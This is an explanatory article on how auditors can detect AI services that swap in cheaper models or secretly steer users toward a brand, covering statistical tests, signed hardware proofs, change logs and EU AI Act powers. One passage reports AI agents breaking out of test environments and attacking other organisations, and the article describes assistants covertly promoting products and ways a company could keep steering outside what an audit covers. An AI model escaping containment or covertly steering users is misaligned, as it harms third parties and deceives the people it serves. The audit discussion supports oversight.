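Honest companies choose different settings for how random answers are, which shifts all the scores together. The test first corrects for that shift, then counts the replies that still score above 3. If a tenth of 200 replies come from a cheaper model, some of those 20 should score above 3 even after the correction.

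In 13 of 16 settings, *API-TAIL* had at least a 69% chance of detecting a 10% substitution with 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16. An adapted version of Gao's test never detected it in the settings where the researchers compared the two. *API-TAIL* also failed every time in one setting, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was an earlier release of the same model. Across 26 services that appeared honest, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%.

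The new test requires the claimed model's weights, which the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't publish. For those models, an auditor can still use Gao's method by saving a few hundred replies from the service on the day of the audit and later comparing new replies with them. If the two sets differ, the audit may no longer apply.

### Signed proof of what software ran

Cai and colleagues consider hardware the most robust solution. Some chips have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. When the service starts, the chip computes and signs a hash of the software and weights in that area. A customer's app can check the signature and compare the hash with the one the auditor recorded. Content Credentials use the same method for photographs.

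Signed proof doesn't slow a busy service much. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip, using the sealed area reduced output by 15% with one request but by less than 3% with 64 at once. Purely mathematical proofs, which need no special chip, have been far slower. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model.

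The company has to agree to provide such proof, and customers have to trust the chip's maker. The proof covers only what runs inside the sealed area. If the program that ranks web pages or inserts advertisements runs on another computer, the company can promote Brand A while the proof stays valid. To prevent this, the hash would have to cover the instructions and the ranking software too. A valid proof shows only that the model is the one the auditor examined, so customers still depend on the quality of the audit.

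### Published instructions and change logs

When a company publishes its assistant's instructions, as xAI does for Grok, anyone can check them for a line about Brand A. But publication doesn't prove that the company uses that text. A signed hash could confirm that the published instructions match the ones in use. A shop that builds its own assistant on someone else's model also adds instructions that the model's developer doesn't publish.

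A change log would list the date and nature of every change to the model, instructions, retrieval, ranking and advertising, so an auditor would know when to test again. Outsiders can partly check whether such a log is complete. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months. Each time, they requested one token and the probabilities of the model's most likely choices for it. Almost any change to the model shifts these probabilities, so the method can detect even one step of further training. They estimate that monitoring a service this way costs $0.14 a year, compared with $146 using Gao's test.

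They found likely changes at many of the companies they tracked. Services at the hosting company Fireworks changed about 2.2 times a year on average, and those at Chutes about 0.8 times. If changes come at a steady rate, the chance that a service is still the same six months after an audit is:

Fireworks: e^(−2.2 × 0.5) ≈ 33%

Chutes: e^(−0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 67%

The method can't distinguish a new sales instruction from a harmless software update, so an alarm is only a reason to ask the company or repeat the audit. It also works only where the company returns the probabilities. Of the services available through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, 23% did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) counts altered instructions among the changes that such monitoring should detect, though its controlled experiments used changes to the models themselves.

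### Who can demand access

Most access to a model's internals depends on the developer's consent. A developer can invite auditors, choose what they see and stop inviting them. The Digital Services Act gives researchers limited rights to a service's data, but not to its model's weights.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission request access to a model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

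The first test of these powers concerns hacking rather than steering. In summer 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations. The two companies volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews).

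*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December, and that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during testing. That objection would be weaker for an assistant already on sale to homeowners. But the Commission would need a reason to investigate, and it is unlikely to make a slight preference for one brand of heat pump its first priority.

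### Secrecy and privacy

Developers have real secrets to protect. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without paying for its training, and can remove its safeguards. Even the probabilities that Chauvin and colleagues rely on can reveal details of a model's design. Cai and colleagues report that several large companies removed or restricted related features after researchers used them to extract such details. A company that publishes the instructions it gives its model may also help people get around its safety rules.

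These are good reasons not to publish the weights, but weaker reasons to refuse a regulator access. An auditor can work on the company's own computers and take away only the results, and Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets. Secrecy is hardest to justify for hidden sales instructions, because a company could withhold the lines that protect against misuse and still publish every line that names a brand, a party or an advertiser.

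Privacy is a stronger objection to sharing logs, because readers can sometimes recognise a person from a conversation even after names are removed. The auditor could instead write a program that counts how often each group of customers got Brand A, and have the company run it and return only the totals. The auditor would then have to trust the company to run the program unaltered on complete logs. With a trusted execution environment, the company could prove that it ran that program, but not that it supplied every conversation.
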